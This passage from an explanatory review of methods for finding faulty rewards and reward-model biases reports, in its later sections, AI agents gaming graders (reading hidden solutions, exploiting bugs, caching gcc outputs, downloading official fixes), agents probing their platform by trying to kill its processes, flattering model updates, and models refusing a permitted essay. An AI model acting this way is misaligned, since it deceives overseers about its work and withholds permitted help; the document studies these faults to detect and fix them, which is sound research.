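The guarantee holds in full only if the adversary finds the worst environment in the set, and it weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. It doesn't cover environments outside the set.

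#### Grid-world results

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with unsupervised environment design, in which a program adjusts the training environments while the policy learns. One method keeps a collection of randomly generated environments where the policy's regret seems high and repeatedly trains the policy on them. Another method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these environments. They compared both methods with domain randomization, which draws environments from a fixed mix, and varied the share of distinguishing environments in that mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

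With domain randomization, the mouse in the first task kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, domain randomization needed only about 1%. ACCEL did best when given the exact highest score possible in each maze, and it was then robust in all three tasks at every share tested, even 1 in 100,000.

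This advantage depended on measuring regret accurately. In the third task, the mouse collects keys and opens chests. Training mazes mostly had many chests and few keys, while test mazes had the reverse. A mouse with the wrong goal would keep collecting keys it didn't need. When ACCEL estimated the best possible score from the highest one seen so far, it did worse than domain randomization. The mouse rarely achieved a high score by chance in mazes with few chests, so ACCEL underestimated the best possible score there and overlooked those mazes.

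The adversary also needed some distinguishing environments to work with. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could copy and vary these environments but could not turn an ordinary maze into one. In a separate test, ACCEL succeeded even when the original mix contained no distinguishing mazes, because its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

#### Why a reward designer cannot use it directly

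Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare environments. They acknowledge that a real reward may be wrong in exactly those environments, and cite inverse reward design as an example.

In the garden example, the quick route through the flowers scores best under the placeholder penalty, so a robot that takes it has zero regret and the adversary would pass over the garden. A robot that happened to go around the flowers would have a regret of 3.8, so the adversary could keep choosing the garden until the robot learned to drive through them.

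A program can search a hundred thousand mazes because it can score the mouse's behaviour automatically. The garden has no trustworthy automatic score until the designer has answered a question about it. Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this with a maximin score that averages regret over candidate rewards, and then consult an expert. Minimax regret training is more useful once the reward is right, when it can keep the policy from learning a convenient substitute.

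### Where passive data does better

The experiments by He and Dragan, like those with *CRED*, compared proposed environments with random or fixed ones but not with usage logs. The case for logs therefore relies mainly on reasoning about what each method can find.

Passive data has its clearest advantage when every candidate reward omits the same feature. If no candidate measures noise, nothing steers the search toward an early-morning delivery past bedroom windows. A robot in use may pass those windows every day, and a resident may complain in the first week. That complaint reaches the designer even if the candidates all agree. OpenAI likewise began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update only once people were using it.

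Someone still has to read the complaint and add the feature. In Feeding, Tien and colleagues removed all information about the food particles from the reward network, while the answers to the comparisons still depended on the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With the information restored, the success rate was 97%. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without seeing the food, so the task was possible without that information. More comparisons would probably not have helped, because the reward network had no information about the food.

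Passive data also has an advantage when the simulator is poor, because logs from real use don't contain the simulator's errors. A search for disagreement can pick out those errors as readily as informative environments. Suppose that 1% of the simulated courtyards contain a bug that lets the robot drive through a hedge, and that candidate rewards disagree strongly about this shortcut. If the designer were shown random courtyards, only one in 100 would waste their time. But a set of 64 candidates would include at least one faulty courtyard 47% of the time, and the program would then rank it near the top.

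A proposed environment can also be free of bugs but so unlikely that the designer's answer hardly matters. Information gain does not depend on how often an environment will occur. A fault that loses 6 points in one courtyard out of 1,000 loses an average of 0.006 points per delivery, while a fault that loses 1 point in half of all courtyards loses an average of 0.5. Faults appear in logs in proportion to how often they occur, so the designer is likely to find the second one first. The search could account for frequency by multiplying each environment's score by its estimated probability, but this would also rank rare catastrophes lower.

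A large fleet can also make up for the inefficiency of random sampling. A single robot that visits 20 random courtyards a day would need about 150 days to have a 95% chance of meeting a one-in-1,000 fault. A hundred robots would need a day and a half. But each time a robot met the fault, it would drive through somebody's real flowers, and under the placeholder reward the logs would record a quick, successful delivery rather than a mistake. If the fault injures people, waiting for it to appear in the logs is not an acceptable way to test for it.

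The designer can combine the methods by searching the logged courtyards. The program would plan for every candidate reward in each real courtyard and show her only the courtyards where the plans differ. This avoids impossible layouts and saves her from watching thousands of routine deliveries. She would still need simulated environments for places the robot hasn't visited yet, and complaints from residents for anything her features don't measure.

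## Searching for faulty features in reward models for language models

The designers in the driving studies could read every weight in their rewards. Developers of language models usually can't. They train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people or other models have marked the better one. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

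P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A scores 3.2 and answer B scores 2.0, the reward model predicts that A wins 77% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the marked pairs, but it doesn't produce a list of weights for features such as length or tone. OpenAI's engineers could not have looked up a goblin weight in the reward that favoured goblins, so they had to compare how it scored different answers.

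The form of the environment depends on what is being tested. For a reward model, it is a prompt with two or more possible answers. For a written specification of how a language model should behave, it is a request that brings two principles into conflict. For a coding agent, it is a task with files, tools and a program that grades the result. Language models can write huge numbers of these cases, so the hard part is deciding which ones reveal a fault.

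| Method | What drives the search | Who judges the cases | Did the repair hold on new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers that differ in one property | A score that changes when it shouldn't | Known correct answers, or language models | Yes, but by very different amounts |
| Answers written to mislead the reward model | A score that contradicts the expected verdict | Language models | On average, for four kinds of altered text |
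| Value conflicts in a specification | Disagreement among finished models | Language models, with examples checked by the researchers | Not tested |
| Planted loopholes | Failures known in advance | A fixed rule in the program | Only warnings in the prompt tested |
| Audits during training | Suspicious actions and unusually high scores | The researchers, from logs | Some fixes moved the fault elsewhere |

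### Pairs that differ in one property

The most direct test changes one property of an answer and keeps the rest the same. For the delivery robot, the equivalent test would compare two routes that take the same time but cross different numbers of flowerbed cells.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. For each question they generated a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length (171 and 184 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores padding should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. All five showed a significant gap. An older model rewarded padding, and did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length. Several newer ones penalised it, so they sometimes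 scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

The same models marked down doubt. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues repaired some of these faults without retraining. Just before it computes a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged the lists for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that tracks padding. They then removed that direction from every new answer:

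new h = h − (p · h) × p

If p pointed along the first number in the list, the formula would set that number to zero and leave the others unchanged. The correction reduced the biases about length, doubt and answer position, including on data not used to find the direction, and did not significantly lower accuracy on a general test. It worked poorly for sycophancy and for a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues think these features are mixed up with signs of real quality, so removing one direction tends to shift the bias instead of eliminating it.

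Developers can also build such pairs into training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* generates answers that improve or worsen in one property that matters. It also adds pairs labelled as ties to teach the model to ignore properties that don't matter. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a training pair with the same content but neutral formatting, length and tone. If the rewritten answer scores below the rejected one, the original preference was based on style. When the program can't produce a valid rewrite, it sets the pair's sensitivity to zero, so an untested pair looks the same as one that passed.

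The tie labels matter because one edit often changes several properties at once. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to reward bullet points. Training on ties teaches it to reward them only when the content is relevant to the question.

### Finding a property nobody has named

These tests begin with a suspected bias, such as length. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases and refine them over several rounds. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

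He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to suggest the reasons behind a reward model's scores, and test each suggestion in both directions:

1. The explainer reads two answers, one scored higher than the other, and describes a behaviour that might account for the gap.
2. Another language model adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
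3. The suggestion passes only if the first score rises and the second falls.
4. The explainer trains on the results, so that it produces more suggestions like those that passed.

After training, 38% to 48% of suggestions passed, depending on the models involved. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training, and 19% to 23% for a method with a fixed list of properties. Even the best explainer was wrong, or at least unconfirmed, more than half the time, so a plausible explanation of a score isn't reliable until someone has tested it.

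The method needed just 50 pairs to find six suspicious features that one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored too highly: padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's context, straying into neighbouring topics, decisive phrasing and precise-looking confidence ranges. To correct this, He and colleagues inserted these features into rejected answers and trained reward models to keep scoring those answers below the preferred ones. They also trained a control on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, which tests how well reward models resist being misled by such features.

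| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

This experiment is useful because its control stands in for passive data collection. Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. On a second test of bias, the targeted pairs had a much clearer advantage for the first two models and almost none for Skywork. General accuracy changed by less than two points either way. Language models wrote and filtered the pairs, though He and colleagues say they reviewed AI-assisted material by hand.

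*BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the last layer of the reward model and chooses the edits for each new dataset based on which properties most influence the scores. Averaged across five reward models, one version raised results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

A developer can also look for patterns in the preference data itself. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a public set of human preferences without being told what to find, and identified length and the wording of refusals. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with an odds ratio of 161. This is not necessarily a fault, because refusing is often the right response to such questions, so a person has to decide. In another part of the data, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant. As with the absent feature, the program can't distinguish clean data from data containing a pattern its checks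 can't express.

### Answers written to mislead the reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do without a list of properties. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to steer a language model towards good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high. To write a good answer with a low score, it works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

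1. A language model trained to give preferred answers lists its five most likely next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of them.
3. The program keeps the token with the lowest score, adjusted for how natural the text sounds.

To find bad answers with high scores, the method starts from a language model trained on reversed preferences and keeps the token that the reward model scores highest. The choice of language model is meant to determine whether the finished answer is good or bad, so a score that doesn't match counts as a failure of the reward model.

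One of the paper's examples tests that guarantee. The reward model gave 3.28 and 2.08 to two answers explaining how to attack a financial institution, and −1.21 to a generated refusal. The refusal is plainly safer, but it is full of misspellings and stray capitals, so a person might not object to its low score. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the generated answers kept their intended character. Pathmanathan and Huang left out human labels because of the cost, and suggest adding them as an extra check.

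REFORM repairs a reward model by taking the 5% of training pairs that the model already fits best, generating misleading versions of them, and retraining from scratch on the old and new pairs together. This increased one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while a rival method expanded it eightfold. The tests used unseen answers that had been padded, misspelled, or altered by capitalising or repeating harmful words. On average, the retrained model lost less accuracy than the original or the rival, though it did slightly worse on capitalisation. The faults tested were not wholly new, since the printed examples of faults that REFORM found include wordy, misspelled and oddly capitalised answers.

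The repair slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary answers, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or about three and nine answers out of 512. Retraining from scratch was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained the existing model further on the new pairs alone, accuracy on the second dataset dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

### Conflicts in a written specification

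REFORM looks for answers that are clearly good or bad, but a specification often fails where nobody can say which answer is right. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such cases by generating requests that set two values against each other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will certainly halve the company's costs.

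They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had three language models write a neutral request for each pair, plus two versions in which the user leans towards one value. After removing failed attempts they had more than 410,000 requests. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it):

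disagreement = standard deviation of the twelve ratings, for whichever value divides the models more

Zhang and colleagues kept requests with a disagreement of at least 1.5. If six models score 6 on a value and the other six score 3, the disagreement is 1.5.

This approach resembles He and Dragan's search for environments that distinguish between candidate rewards, but it compares finished models instead. Models from different companies may answer differently because the companies want different things. Five OpenAI models provide a cleaner test, because OpenAI trains them all to follow one published specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the five models' answers to 1,000 requests of each kind complied with that specification.

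| Requests | All five models comply | All five breach or may breach the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Random value conflicts | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five varied answers all fail, the problem is most likely in the text of the rules. For some requests, refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions, while helping broke a safety rule. Disagreement between models is therefore useful for filtering requests, although even in the last row of the table, at least one model's answer passed for about 95% of the requests.

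The percentages depend heavily on the judges, any two of whom agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. At the highest levels of disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% of requests by majority vote, but on 49.4% if a single judge's objection counted as a failure. Zhang and colleagues checked examples and found that most splits between judges came from different readings of the specification, not from carelessness, so the splits are a second way to find unclear passages.

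A search for disagreement also misses problems when all the models respond the same way. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the specification's rule about presenting any point of view. One could equally conclude that the rule needs an exception. Either way, the search would miss this request, just as it misses the garden when every candidate reward sends the robot through the flowers. The study recommends clearer definitions and more examples, but it doesn't test a rewritten specification.

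### Loopholes planted on purpose

None of these searches shows how many faults it missed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) removes that uncertainty for a small set of faults by planting them. The researchers placed text-based games inside a mock file system containing the hidden solution, a bug in the game's code, or an opponent's instructions, which the agent could read or in some cases edit. A fixed rule records whether the agent exploits the loophole, so no person or language model has to judge.

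Twelve models played 21 games, in runs of three. On average they exploited a loophole in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They exploited the bug most often, in 34.8% of runs, and edited the opponent's instructions least often, in 3.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs, so avoiding one loophole is little evidence that a model will avoid another.

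In separate experiments with five of the models, harder games generally led to more hacking. An explicit ban reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games, and once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

The measurement shows only that an agent read the solution file. The rule counts any reading as a hack, even if the agent opened the file by accident and didn't use it. The rates also describe how agents respond to faults the researchers already knew about, not how well unknown faults can be found. Researchers could still use planted faults to test the search methods fairly, by hiding twenty in a set of environments and counting how many each method finds.

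### Faults found during training

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a capable system that searched for faulty reward features without being asked. The researchers' company, General Reasoning, trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. The researchers audited the environments before launch, then every one to three days during the run, using logs of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions at a time.

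They looked for events that should be impossible, sessions lost to crashes, and actions such as reading the grader's files. They also checked for large clusters of sessions with identical scores, and reconstructed the work done in the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment. This last check treats an excellent score as suspicious, as does ReQueST, which generates behaviour with a very high predicted reward.

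By the end they had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many of these dealt with crashes, time limits or agents interfering with one another's files rather than faulty rewards. The most widespread reward fault was leaked answers, which affected 60 environments.

Some faults would have been easy to catch before training an agent. In a graphics task, the expected result was failure in 93% of the visible tests of one function. A driver in which that function always failed scored 0.71 to 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. Submitting a program that always fails is enough to reveal this fault, and Zarov and colleagues now check that constant and empty answers score about zero.

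Exploiting another fault took more ingenuity. Agents had to write a C compiler and could use an existing one, gcc, for the final steps. To catch memorised answers, the grader also ran copies of the public test programs with only the names and spacing changed. One agent ran gcc on the public programs and stored the outputs in a table whose index ignored names and spacing. The table handled all 518 altered programs, and the agent scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. When the researchers altered the code more deeply, the table failed on 98.6% of programs. They say that only freshly generated tests would close the loophole completely.

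Repairs did not always work. In one set of coding tasks, agents found the official fix in the project's version history. After the researchers removed it, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Hardening also blocked some honest work.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that training the system exposes faults most thoroughly, since many kinds of fault first appeared in its behaviour rather than in code review. This is good evidence that their checks before launch were insufficient, but not that searching beforehand is futile. They do not say how many faults they caught before launch, so the share they missed is unknown, and the faults found later are necessarily ones the first audits missed. They also did not try the kind of search that He and Dragan propose.

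Waiting for training to expose faults is risky. In 25 environments, agents probed the platform that ran them, such as by trying to kill its processes, although the researchers found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models that learned to exploit rewards in coding tasks later behaved badly in other ways.

A short trial run before launch would catch some faults more readily than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted shortcuts in rewards and measured when models began to use them. Models took more training steps to start using shortcuts that were less related to the task, whether the planted bonus was small or large. A trial that stops early will therefore tend to miss the shortcuts least related to the task, which are also the ones a developer is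 least likely to think of testing.
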